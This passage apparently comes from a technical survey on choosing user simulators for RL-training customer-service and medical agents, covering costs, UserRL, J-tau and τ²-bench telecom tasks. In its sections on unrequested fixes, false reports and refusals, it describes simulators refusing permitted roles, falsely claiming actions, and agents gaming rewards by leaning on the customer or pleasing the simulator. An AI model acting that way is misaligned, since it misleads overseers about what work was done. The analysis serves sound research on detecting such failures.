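Most of that input is repeated text. With prefix caching, the server stores its computation for text it has processed and reuses it when the next request begins with the same text. Only 1,000 + 9 × 200 = 2,800 of the 19,000 tokens are new. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the conversation costs $0.0069 instead of $0.0215. The server can't reuse anything after the first change in the prompt, so a list of completed goals that changes every turn should go after the conversation history.

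The alternative is to rent a machine and run an open model on it. Suppose a machine with eight GPUs costs $24 an hour and can handle 10,000 conversations an hour.

| Option | 33,000 conversations | 1 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| API without caching | $710 | $21,500 |
| API with caching | $230 | $6,900 |
| Rented machine, always busy | $80 | $2,400 |
| Rented machine, kept on for a 36-hour run | $860 | Not enough time |

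A rented machine costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so it suits large runs or several runs that share one simulator. For a small run, the API is cheaper unless the simulator fits on one or two GPUs.

Actual prices vary far more than this table shows. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* gives costs per 100 valid conversations, or about $0.14 per conversation for GPT-5.6-Sol, $0.007 for GPT-5.6-Luna and $0.0005 for the 8-billion-parameter UserLM-2.0. At those rates, 33,000 conversations would cost about $4,500 with Sol, $230 with Luna and $17 with UserLM-2.0, and a million would cost about $137,000, $7,100 and $500. The paper's conversations had at most five user turns, so longer ones would cost more.

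If the simulator writes 300 tokens of hidden reasoning before each message, the cached conversation in the example costs $0.022, about three times as much as without it. A separate judge model can cost even more, as it did in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*.

Slow replies also cost money, because the agent's GPUs may sit idle until they arrive. Suppose the slowest conversation in each batch has ten user turns, and each reply takes 3 seconds. Over 130 training steps, the waiting adds up to 65 minutes, or $26 on an eight-GPU machine. At 20 seconds per reply, it takes over seven hours and costs about $170, or about $1,400 on 64 GPUs. A system like Meituan's, which doesn't wait for slow conversations, avoids most of this cost. Otherwise, a faster simulator can be worth a higher price per token.

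### The eight environments of UserRL

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to deal with users in several kinds of task, and compared a cheap simulator with an expensive one. They built eight environments, five for training and three for testing only.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Used in training |
|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Find out a traveller's preferences and choose bookings | Yes |
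| TauGym | Complete τ-bench's shop and airline tasks | Yes |
| PersuadeGym | Change the user's mind about a controversial claim | Yes |
| TurtleGym | Work out the hidden twist in a story | Yes |
| FunctionGym | Work out a hidden rule for combining four numbers | Yes |
| IntentionGym | Ask about the missing details of a vague request | No |
| TelepathyGym | Guess what the user is thinking of | No |
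| SearchGym | Answer factual questions with a search engine | No |

The agent uses a single tool with up to three options: talk to the user, search for information, or submit an answer. In TauGym, "search" lists the shop's tools and "answer" calls one of them. This interface made familiar tasks much harder. GPT-4o solved only 3% of the TauGym tasks and an untrained Qwen3-32B solved none, although MUA-RL reports that a Qwen3 model of the same size solved 47.6% of τ-bench's retail tasks. So part of what the agents learned was probably how to use the interface.

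The choice of simulator can affect the scoring as well as the conversation. In PersuadeGym, one call to the model writes the user's reply and reports the user's new opinion, which determines the reward. A more agreeable simulator therefore gives a higher reward for the same argument. IntentionGym separates replying from scoring. One call writes the reply without access to the list of missing details, so it can't leak them, and another call checks which details the agent's question covered.

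In FunctionGym, ordinary code rather than a language model calculates the user's replies. Yet in *MIMESIS*, the FunctionGym score more than tripled when the MIMESIS simulator replaced GPT-5.5 in training. If that project kept UserRL's design, more realistic replies in FunctionGym can't explain the gain. The agent may have learned something useful in the other environments, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

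### Rewards and the supervised start

UserRL's environments give rewards during the conversation, such as 0.2 for a useful question about travel preferences and 1 for the best booking. GRPO needs one score for the whole conversation, and Qian and colleagues tried two ways to calculate it:

sum: R = r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_T

discounted: R = r_1 + γ r_2 + ... + γ^(T−1) r_T, with γ = 0.8

If an agent earns its only reward, a 1, on turn 2, the discounted score is 0.8. If it earns the same reward on turn 6, the score is 0.8^5, or 0.33. The undiscounted sum of rewards is 1 in both cases.

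They also varied how to credit single turns. The simplest scheme gives each turn only its own reward. Training with it collapsed quickly, because a question that helps the agent succeed later often earns nothing itself. The other schemes were:

- **Equal:** Every turn gets the same credit, as in ordinary GRPO.
- **Future reward:** Each turn gets the discounted sum of the rewards from that point on, so a question just before a success gets most of the credit for it.
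- **Rescaled:** A curve lifts small rewards, so that 0 becomes 0.5, 0.2 becomes 0.69 and 1 stays at 1.

| Credit for turns | Conversation score | 4-billion agent | 8-billion agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Rescaled | Discounted | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Future reward | Discounted | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Equal | Sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

These are averages over all eight environments. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.293 and GPT-4o scored 0.445. Discounting helped both agents, and the elaborate schemes for dividing credit among turns didn't beat equal credit. TauGym is a partial exception, because the 8-billion-parameter agent did best there with the undiscounted sum (21% of tasks, compared with 18% for the best overall scheme). The gap is five tasks out of 165, so it could easily be chance, but a shop has little reason to assume that discounting will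 help.

All these agents began by imitating successful conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. This supervised start took about an hour on four GPUs. Agents trained without it stopped improving early and scored lower, in some environments less than half as much as the agents that had it. The unfamiliar interface may explain part of this, because an agent that can't use the tool earns no rewards to learn from. MUA-RL used the ordinary τ-bench tools, and reinforcement learning improved its agents even without a supervised start.

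### Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o as the training user

Qian and colleagues estimated that one run makes about 4 million requests to the simulator, based on 2,000 tasks, 15 passes over the tasks, eight attempts per task in each pass and up to 16 turns per attempt. With the prompt and message lengths in the cost example, those 240,000 conversations would need 9.6 billion input tokens if each lasted 16 turns. The team therefore used the open model Qwen3-32B as the user in most training runs and GPT-4o only in the tests, which need far fewer requests.

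Qian and colleagues also trained both agents with GPT-4o as the simulated user. These agents generally scored higher, and their rewards grew slightly faster. But GPT-4o was also the simulated user in the tests, so, as they acknowledge, the agents may have scored higher because they were used to it, not because it was better for training.

They also conclude that agents trained with the cheaper user transfer well to GPT-4o. But every agent had already imitated conversations with GPT-4o as the user during its initial supervised training, which weakens this conclusion. The agents trained with Qwen3-32B still improved a great deal, which supports using an open model when the budget is tight. The comparison doesn't show how the agents would handle a user unlike either model.

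Qian and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o with five computer science PhD students in two of the guessing games. In TelepathyGym, the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 61% to 78% and the 8-billion-parameter agent's from 56% to 78%. In TurtleGym, the smaller agent's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The students gave more informative answers than GPT-4o, which could answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe". One student, for example, told the agent that an event happened in the past, "but not that far".

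The students in these tests didn't play with untrained agents, so nobody knows how much of the improvement from training would carry over to people. Shop customers also have less reason to give hints than volunteers in a guessing game. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* goes too far when it describes the tests as confirming UserRL's gains.

### Ranking open models by their errors

A simulator's own mistakes are easier to measure than its effect on training. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the τ-bench family of tasks into Japanese and had to choose a model to play the customer. They considered three open models that could run on eight H100 GPUs and paired each with three agents. Two agents were strong, and they included the third, Qwen3.5-9B, to check that the simulator also behaved properly with a weaker one. Behaving properly with weaker agents matters in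 training too, because the agent starts weak and improves.

GPT-5.6 Sol then read each conversation alongside the customer's instructions and classified the customer's errors by type and severity. The table shows the percentage of conversations with a critical error, meaning one that affected the result.

| Simulated customer | GLM-5.2 as agent | Qwen3.5-397B as agent | Qwen3.5-9B as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
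| GLM-5.2 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.0 | 45.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3 | 52.3 | 41.7 |

GLM-5.2 was the clear choice for the simulator, though it still spoiled about a fifth of the conversations. Ranking the two models by their skill as agents would have put Qwen3.5-397B first, since it solved 85.1% of the Japanese retail tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 81.6%. But Qwen3.5-397B made about twice as many critical errors as GLM-5.2 when playing the customer.

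Better instructions may help as much as a better model. Most of the failures that the judge blamed on the simulated customer happened because it ended the conversation too early, and only the general guidelines cover when to stop. Yano and colleagues originally wrote these guidelines in Japanese. When they gave the simulator the guidelines in English, kept the scenarios in Japanese and told it to speak Japanese, the customer caused 12 failures in 342 retail conversations with the GLM-5.2 agent, down from 36. For simulators that speak a language other than English, this change is worth testing before paying for a larger model.

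### Does a larger simulator train a better agent?

*Not Every User Says It All* reports a small experiment on this question. Bao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks with either gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b as the user, open models from OpenAI with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. They tested each resulting agent with both users on 34 tasks, three times each.

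| Training user | Passes through the data | Success with 20b user | Success with 120b user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 41.2% | 36.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 46.1% | 44.1% |

After four passes, each agent scored higher than the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with. After eight, the agent trained with the larger simulator scored higher when both were tested with the smaller simulator, and the two agents tied when tested with the larger simulator. On average, testing an agent with the simulator it had trained with raised its score by 6.4 points after four passes and lowered it by 1.5 points after eight.

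Each agent came from a single training run, and scores varied by 3 to 10 points between rounds of testing, so none of these differences is reliable. Three points is only three conversations out of 102. The experiment gives no good reason to pay for the larger simulator, but it is too small to show that size doesn't matter. Suh and colleagues also studied size effects in their larger comparison of simulators.

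Making a fine-tuned simulator larger seems to bring modest benefits. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a measure of how closely the simulator's messages match the statistics of human text rose from 0.76 with 4 billion parameters to 0.86 with 12 billion, and was 0.85 with 27 billion. The correlation between the simulator's ratings and the reference ratings rose from 0.39 to 0.43 to 0.45 across the same sizes. There is therefore more reason to choose a large simulator if it will grade the agent than if a state check will.

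A simulator's training method can matter more than its size. UserLM-2.0, with 8 billion parameters, produced valid conversations more than three times as often as the larger SFTUser-14B.

### When the agent and the user come from one family

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they may write alike and make the same assumptions. Suppose Yusuf Rossi asks for "something similar" to his old keyboard. If the agent and the simulator both take this to mean the same size, the agent can guess correctly without asking, and training will reward the guess, even though a real customer might have meant the same sound. The agent could also come to rely on phrasing that the simulator understands better than people do.

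The available evidence doesn't show that using the same model for the customer and the agent has a large effect. In J-tau's table, the customer made a critical error in an average of 34.8% of conversations when GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.5-397B played both sides, and in 36.1% when one of them talked to the other, a negligible difference. But these figures count only the customer's mistakes, and two models with the same blind spot could have a conversation with no visible mistakes.

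*MIMESIS* offers an indirect test of whether agents learn habits that work especially well with the simulator's model family. When GPT-5.6 played the user, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 trailed the agent trained with the MIMESIS simulator by 4.3 points, more than the average gap of 3.4 points over the nine test users. Family-specific habits should have made the gap smaller with GPT-5.6. The MIMESIS simulator and the agent trained with it are both Qwen models, and that agent kept its advantage when models from Anthropic, Google and Moonshot played the user.

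None of these experiments varied only the simulator's model family. The cheapest precaution is to test the agent with a simulated user from another developer and a judge from a third.

### When the simulator refuses to play

Developers train general models to decline some requests, and such a model may also decline to play the user. Claude Opus 5 did this in the persuasion tasks of the MIMESIS tests. In these tasks, the user starts out strongly agreeing with a claim, and UserRL's scoring rule sets the reward to the number of steps the user moves towards strong disagreement, divided by six. A user that refuses to take part never moves, so the agent scores zero. Refusals also distort comparisons between test users, because two agents can't differ on tasks where both must score zero. Claude Opus 5 was the test user that showed the smallest gap between agents trained with MIMESIS and agents trained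 with GPT-5.5.

In training, a simulator that always refuses would waste money but do little direct harm, since a group in which every reward is zero gives GRPO no learning signal. Occasional refusals are more dangerous, because if the simulator refuses only when the agent argues forcefully, training will penalise forceful arguments. The agent might then learn to be bland even as its reward rises.

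Retrying or explaining the role more clearly may fix some refusals. If they persist, the builder should use another model for those scenarios and exclude the refused episodes from the reward. Subjects other than persuasion probably risk refusals too, so scenarios with abusive customers or patients who describe self-harm are worth testing before a long run.

### A selection procedure

A builder can usually narrow the choice to one simulator with four tests, starting with the cheapest:

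1. **Audit the errors.** Run each candidate with one strong and one weak agent on the same scenarios. Count critical errors, refusals and early endings, and read a sample to check the judge. With 200 conversations per candidate, an error rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. This is enough to tell 20% from 40%, but not from 25%.
2. **Check the difficulty.** Compare a fixed agent's success rate with each simulator and with people. In *MIMESIS*, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users, 82% to 84% with three leading commercial models as the user, and 48% to 49% with two small Qwen models that had no special training. Every simulator trained for the role came within 10.3 points of the human figure. An easy user also wastes computation. If every task had a success rate of 84%, all eight attempts would succeed in a quarter of the groups, and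 GRPO would learn nothing from them. At 64%, that would happen in only 3%.
3. **Train briefly with the best two.** Use the same agent and tasks, at least two runs per simulator, and a test user that neither run has met. Test at several points, since the ranking can change during training. Broken output needs care too. Yano and colleagues found that τ-bench dropped conversations in which the agent kept sending empty replies, which gave a 4-billion-parameter model a score of 93.3% on airline tasks. Counting those conversations as failures reduced it to 28.7%. The builder should count the agent's broken replies as failures and discard conversations that the simulator breaks.
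4. **Calculate the cost per usable episode.** This has to include the agent's side of the conversation, because a spoiled episode wastes that as well:

cost per usable episode = ( c_user + c_agent + c_judge ) / q

Here each c is one model's cost per episode, including any waiting, and q is the share of episodes the builder can keep. Suppose the agent costs $0.03 per episode and there is no judge. One simulator costs $0.005 and spoils 46% of its conversations, and another costs $0.01 and spoils 22%. A usable episode costs $0.035/0.54, or 6.5 cents, with the cheaper simulator and $0.04/0.78, or 5.1 cents, with the other. The cheaper simulator would look better if we counted only the simulator's own cost, which is 0.9 cents per usable episode against 1.3.

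Which simulator is cheaper depends heavily on which conversations count as usable. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost about $0.04 per conversation, less than a third as much as GPT-5.6-Sol. But 100 valid conversations cost $1,331 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $205 with GPT-5.6-Sol. Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's conversations failed on naturalness or the end marker. A team that needs neither would keep far more of them, and might find DeepSeek-V4-Pro cheaper.

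## Users who also act on shared state

In phone support, both the customer and the agent can make changes, a setting known as dual control. This differs from a shop, where the agent makes every change and the customer only talks.

Suppose a customer's phone has no service because of an unpaid bill. The agent can see the account but not the phone. The customer can pay the bill and restart the phone but can't reactivate the line. Under the telecom rules of τ²-bench, the repair would go like this:

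| Turn | Bill | Line | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer reports "No Service" | Overdue | Suspended | No signal |
| 2. The agent looks up the account and sends a payment request | Awaiting payment | Suspended | No signal |
| 3. The customer opens the request and pays | Paid | Suspended | No signal |
| 4. The agent checks the payment and reactivates the line | Paid | Active | No signal |
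| 5. The agent asks for a restart, and the customer restarts the phone | Paid | Active | Signal |
| 6. The customer reads the status bar, reports a signal and leaves | Paid | Active | Signal |

After turn 4, everything the agent can see is correct, but the phone still doesn't work. An agent that ends the conversation at that point fails the task. The order of the steps also matters, because restarting the phone before turn 4 would change nothing.

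### The formal model

Barres and colleagues describe this setting as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that more than one player acts, and "partially observable" means that each player sees only part of the state. The model has seven parts:

( S, {A_i}, {O_i}, T, R, U, M ), with i = agent or user

- **S, the state:** This combines the agent's database (customers, lines and bills), the user's database (the phone and its settings) and the history of the conversation.
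- **A_i, the actions of player i:** On each turn, one player either calls one of its own tools or sends a message. Only the agent can reactivate a line, and only the user can restart the phone.
- **O_i, the observations of player i:** A player sees the results of its own tool calls and the other player's messages.
- **T, the transition function:** Given the state and an action, it returns the new state and what each player observes. An action on one side can affect the other, as when the agent enables roaming and the phone can then connect abroad.
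- **R, the reward:** This is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the state.
- **U, the instructions:** The user gets a scenario, and the agent gets the company's rules.
- **M, the messages:** These are all the things the players can say to each other.

Both players in a textbook Dec-POMDP try to maximise the shared reward, but in agent training normally only the agent learns, and the user remains part of the environment. Because the user can also change the shared state, its actions alone can earn the reward.

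### How the telecom tasks work

Each telecom task combines faults, and each fault comes with code that creates it, tool calls that repair it, and an assertion, a condition that must hold at the end. In one task, the setup code turns on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card. The solution is to turn off airplane mode and reinsert the card, and the assertion is that the phone's service status is "connected".

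Barres and colleagues sorted the faults into 15 groups, putting faults that can't occur together in the same group. A program takes at most one fault from each group, which gives 2,285 possible tasks. The benchmark uses 114 of them, with two to nine faults each and solutions of up to 12 actions. The hardest involve picture messages, which need mobile data, which in turn needs phone service.

Telecom scoring originally used only the assertions, while retail scoring checks the whole database. A telecom agent could therefore sell a customer extra data when the real problem was a phone setting, and still earn full reward if no assertion covered the sale.

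The user's tools also determine what the simulator can truthfully report. In a published transcript of the SIM card task, the agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether there are any signal bars. The simulator answers both questions after calling a tool that returns a readout of the phone's settings. The readout also lists the SIM card as invalid, but the simulator doesn't mention it because the agent didn't ask. After the simulator turns off airplane mode, the status bar still shows no signal, so the agent has to keep looking for the cause.

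Without these tools, the scenario would have to specify what the phone shows after every possible repair. Under its guidelines, the simulator may not make up tool results or use a tool that the agent hasn't asked for. If the agent requests several actions at once, the simulator must ask the agent to request them one at a time. The agent sees the customer's messages but not the simulator's tool calls.

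### Acting alone and guiding a customer

In 2025 tests where GPT-4.1 simulated the customer, telecom was the hardest domain for GPT-4.1 as the agent. It solved 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% in retail and 56% in airline. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42% of the telecom tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%.

Barres and colleagues then gave the agent all the tools, including the customer's, and replaced the conversation with a written description of the problem. In a separate test, they gave the agent the correct sequence of actions in advance but left the customer in control of the phone.

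| Agent | Controls every tool | Has to guide the customer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 52% | 34% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | about 67% | 42% | 25 points |

The difference is a fair measure of how much harder the task is when the agent has to work through another person. It includes the difficulty of giving instructions and also of finding out who the customer is and what would count as success, both of which the written description stated.

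GPT-4.1 failed almost half the tasks even when it had every tool and no customer to guide. Knowing the correct actions in advance helped both models, especially o4-mini, so diagnosis was also a problem. With a customer, success fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. On those tasks, the advantage of working alone shrank from 30 or 40 points to less than 20.

The customer's persona also affected how well agents did. Agents tended to do better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with an anxious 64-year-old who found technical terms confusing. When the customer had no persona, agents did about as badly as with the anxious customer, or worse.

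### Current scores and a test of agent teams

Several small models now solve most of the telecom tasks. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran six models on 50 of these tasks, three times each, with GPT-5.2 as the customer. They also tested whether a team of three copies of the same model would do better than a single agent. One copy, the orchestrator, planned the work and talked to the customer, another used the company's tools, and the third advised on the rules.

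| Model | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.3% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.3% | 33.3% |

The single-agent scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the simulated customer and the selection of tasks have changed. The scores also don't match the models' general ability. Qwen3.5-4B, which ran on a laptop, beat all four commercial models. In retail, the five models with comparable results scored much closer together, from 68% to 80%. Some developers may have trained their models on similar phone-support tasks, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

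The teams did worse with every model. Across all three domains, they lost in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed the basic validity checks and tied in the other. Kim and colleagues had found that, on tasks without users, teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. Only two comparisons were clearly below that level, both in telecom, and the teams lost both.

Part of the loss came from a token limit. Each team could write about four times as many tokens as a single agent used in a fairly long conversation, and 68% of the Gemini 3 Flash telecom conversations reached that limit. Without it, the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, while the GPT-5-nano team still scored 10 points below the single agent.

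The design was also flawed because the orchestrator couldn't see the tool definitions. The second agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for database changes exactly as written. Showing the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 13 of 18 orders in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the full experiment. In one of the five remaining failures, the orchestrator ordered the second agent to use a tool that only the customer had. The results are good evidence against this particular team, but one whose orchestrator can see the tool definitions might do better.

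### Fitting long conversations into memory

Because the customer takes one action at a time, a repair with 12 actions can require a long conversation. Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*, built a training system for such conversations at the bank Capital One. A wrapper around each benchmark runs the episodes and keeps benchmark-specific details out of the GRPO training code.

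The main obstacle was memory. A language model compares each token with the earlier ones, a process called attention, so a simple implementation stores a table of scores that grows with the square of the conversation's length. At 20,000 tokens, each table has 400 million positions. Faster methods avoid storing the table, but their standard versions may not support every model's attention. The model here has a learned "sink" that absorbs some of the attention. Cheng and colleagues showed that they could compute ordinary attention first and then multiply the output by

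α = σ( ℓ − s )

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, s is the learned value of the sink, and σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the exponentiated scores add up to 9 and the sink contributes 1, the output shrinks to 9/10 of its size.

With 4,096 tokens, this reduced peak memory from 28.06 to 22.52 gigabytes. With 8,192 tokens, the original method ran out of memory and the new one needed 25.53 gigabytes. The telecom rules alone take up thousands of tokens, so even 8,192 tokens would leave limited room for a conversation.

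The paper describes its setting as dual control, but the only training run it reports is in retail, where the customer has no tools. The success rate rose from about 25% early in the run to 44% later. Cheng and colleagues estimated these figures from screenshots of a single run, so the figures show that the system can train an agent but give little indication of how well it does so. They also don't show whether the system would work when customers act too.

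### Transfer from shops and airlines to telecom

An agent can improve at phone support without training with a customer who has tools. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, then tested them on telecom. All the models began by imitating the conversations released with MUA-RL. Some then trained with ordinary GRPO, and others with FACA, a version that also gives credit for the customer's reactions.

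In FACA, the simulator privately labels its reaction each time it replies. Confirming something, giving requested information or closing the conversation counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing its mind counts as −1, and a vague reply counts as 0. The training code compares each label with those at the same turn in other attempts, then adds the result to the usual advantage:

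A = A_outcome + λ · A_reaction

The weight λ is at most 0.5, which reduces the risk that the agent learns to please the simulator without solving the problem. The table gives telecom success rates in percent on τ²-bench and its successor, τ³-bench. The reinforcement-learning scores are averages of three training runs.

| Training | 8B, τ² | 8B, τ³ | 14B, τ² | 14B, τ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 23.7 |
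| Imitation only | 2.6 | 28.9 | 1.8 | 16.7 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 30.7 | 29.8 | 26.3 | 50.6 |
| Imitation, then FACA | 41.2 | 53.5 | 83.6 | 82.7 |

Ordinary GRPO substantially improved three of the four scores, while FACA improved all four. For the 8-billion-parameter model, randomising the labels removed FACA's telecom gain, so the content of the reactions mattered. FACA had mixed effects in retail, where the larger model scored 62.3% on τ²-bench with FACA and 69.0% with GRPO. The difference between domains may arise because FACA teaches the agent to make clear requests, which matter more in telecom than in retail.

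The τ²-bench scores before training are suspiciously low. MUA-RL's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 24.8%. Some of the larger gains on this benchmark may come from learning to cope with the test format.

Imitation can also help in telecom if the examples are suitable. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) compared several sets of training conversations. The sets that combined user-focused dialogue with real tool execution gave the best overall results, particularly in telecom.

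### When the customer fixes the phone unasked

The simulated customer is usually a capable language model that can troubleshoot a phone without help. If the phone has no signal, the customer might check airplane mode and turn it off before the agent suggests anything. The assertion then passes, and training rewards the agent for whatever it said. Bao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Not Every User Says It All* by using τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the customer has no tools, so success can be attributed to the agent.

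The rule against using tools unasked prevents the most obvious cases, but a vague request can get around it. If the agent says "please check your settings and fix anything that looks wrong", a capable simulator can do the whole diagnosis. An agent could learn to rely on such requests, even though they would be useless to the anxious 64-year-old.

Unrequested help can also cause failures. The airplane mode tool reverses the current setting, so if the customer has already turned airplane mode off and then calls the tool again on the agent's instruction, airplane mode comes back on.

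A builder can detect unrequested repairs by having a judge model check, for each of the customer's tool calls, whether the agent's previous message asked for that specific action. Running the simulator with an agent that only says "I see, please go on" is also useful, because the customer can solve any repair task this agent passes alone.

### When the customer reports an action it never took

A simulator can also say it has done something without calling the tool, as in the airplane mode example from *UserProxyBench*. In the unpaid bill case, if the simulator falsely reported a restart, the agent would see an active line and a paid bill but no obvious reason for the fault. The agent might then transfer the customer to a human and receive no reward, even though its diagnosis was correct.

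This error is easy to detect because the program records every tool call. When the customer claims to have changed something, the program can look for a matching successful call made since the agent's request. If there isn't one, it can return the message to the simulator before the agent sees it. The same check should cover readings, such as a claim that the phone shows full signal. Kong and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by giving telecom customers a separate prompt for using tools.

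Real customers make false reports too, so a few scenarios could include them deliberately. The agent would then need a fair way to discover the mistake, such as asking what the status bar shows.

### When the reward can't tell who fixed the fault

Even if the customer does only what the agent asks, the final state doesn't show how much of the work the agent did. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw the effect of this when they used PPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model on telecom, with GPT-4o as the customer. The agent increasingly asked the customer to make repairs and used its own tools less. By about step 60, most of its successes were on faults that the customer could repair, while faults that needed the agent's tools remained hard.

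Guiding the customer is the right approach for many faults, but it was also the agent's easiest source of reward, so the agent was getting less practice at everything else. In the unpaid bill case, such an agent might keep suggesting restarts and never reactivate the line.

Zou and colleagues reduced the problem by moving credit between steps within an episode:

Â(t) = A(t) + λ · u(t)

Here u(t) is 1/P for each of the P good steps and −1/N for each of the N bad ones. With two good steps and four bad ones, each good step gets +0.5 and each bad step gets −0.25, so the six values add up to zero. When the method was tested on an agent that controlled every tool, a step counted as good if it completed an expected action for the first time, and as bad if it was an invalid or repeated tool call.

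With a customer in the conversation, the method raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 over the same 70 training steps, and the agent used its own tools more. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing control, because feedback on individual steps would probably help in any long task.

Because the tools are ordinary code, a builder can check whose actions earned the reward by replaying an episode's tool calls from the same starting state, leaving out the customer's unrequested ones. If the assertion now fails, the reward depended on those calls. Replaying only the customer's calls shows whether the agent's own calls were needed.

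The scoring can also check who took each action. τ²-bench's task files list the expected actions and who should take them, and Yang and Shi note that 7 of their 50 telecom tasks included actions in the reward. Requiring particular actions is safest for steps that have no substitute, such as reactivating a suspended line. For other tasks, the builder can track success separately for faults that need the agent's tools, the customer's tools or both. This would show when an agent has stopped using its own tools, even if its average success is rising.

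## Simulated patients, students and clients

Yusuf Rossi knows what he wants from the shop, and the database shows whether he got it. A patient may not know which fact matters, may hide it out of shame, or may describe it wrongly. Students often can't say what they have misunderstood, and a sales client can refuse an offer without saying why. Success is also harder to score, because it means a correct diagnosis, a gain in skill or a change of mind. Often one language model plays the person and another grades the conversation, so an agent can do well with both without helping anyone. Tests with people therefore matter even more here than for a shop.

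### Turning a case record into a patient

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to hold medical consultations by text. A program first draws a patient's age, home, personality and complaint at random, covering 81 conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes a medical record around a diagnosis, using a database of which symptoms go with which diseases. Another model call rejects or corrects self-contradictory records, and the program removes near-duplicates.

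One of the resulting patients is Wendi, who is 33 and has swollen lips:

| Part of the script | Content |
|---|---|
| Complaint | Both lips have been swelling since last night, and she suspects an allergy |
| Manner | Polite but terse, and volunteers almost nothing |
| If asked about medicines | She takes "a blood pressure pill" |
| Hidden fact | She started taking lisinopril two weeks ago |
| What releases it | The doctor asks for the exact name or class of the pill |

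Lisinopril can cause this kind of swelling, but Wendi has no reason to connect the two. She doesn't mention the drug when asked a general question about her medical history. In the published conversation, the agent first checks that she can breathe normally. It later asks about blood pressure medication, learns that she takes a pill and asks for its name. It then files the correct diagnosis, sends her to emergency care and tells her to stop taking the drug.

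The conversation also shows how a simulated patient can mislead an agent. The agent asks about smoking, alcohol and drugs in one message, and Wendi replies, "No, nothing else." In her script, she drinks at weekends. The simulator's instructions are to answer only the first of several questions, so she may have meant only that she doesn't smoke. But the agent could easily record that she doesn't drink.

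A simulator's prompt also contains information that a real patient wouldn't have. For example, Wendi's script labels the lisinopril as critical. Liévin and colleagues have the simulator check each draft reply for 11 faults, including knowledge that the patient couldn't have. Leaving the diagnosis out of the prompt would be safer, but the simulator may need it to answer unexpected questions about symptoms.

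*Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its simulated patients on real conversations between doctors and patients. A model summarised each conversation as a case and added invented symptoms that fit the diagnosis, because the original doctor might not have asked about them.

### Rewarding questions, diagnosis and safety

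Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent, DoctorAgent-RL, with a reward that needs no judge model for the diagnosis:

R = 5 × ( F1_diagnosis + F1_advice ) + R_questions + R_rules

F1 scores the agent's answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shares with the correct one. This is easy to compute but crude. If the correct diagnosis is "type 2 diabetes", the wrong answer "type 1 diabetes" scores 0.67. If the correct diagnosis is "stomach ulcer", the equally correct "gastric ulcer" scores 0.5.

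Each question that the patient answers normally adds 1 point, and each one the patient refuses to answer subtracts 2. Nine answered questions earn 9 points, almost as much as the 10 for a perfect diagnosis and perfect advice. This encourages the agent to keep asking, even when the answers help little. The agent loses 2 points for breaking the question format and 5 for failing to give a diagnosis in time.

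*DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to score every message for eight qualities, including safety, reasoning and empathy. An unsafe message gets a reward of −1, and one with seriously faulty reasoning or medical facts gets −0.75, however empathetic it is. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum of the eight scores. A correct final diagnosis adds 1 point, and a partly correct one adds 0.5.

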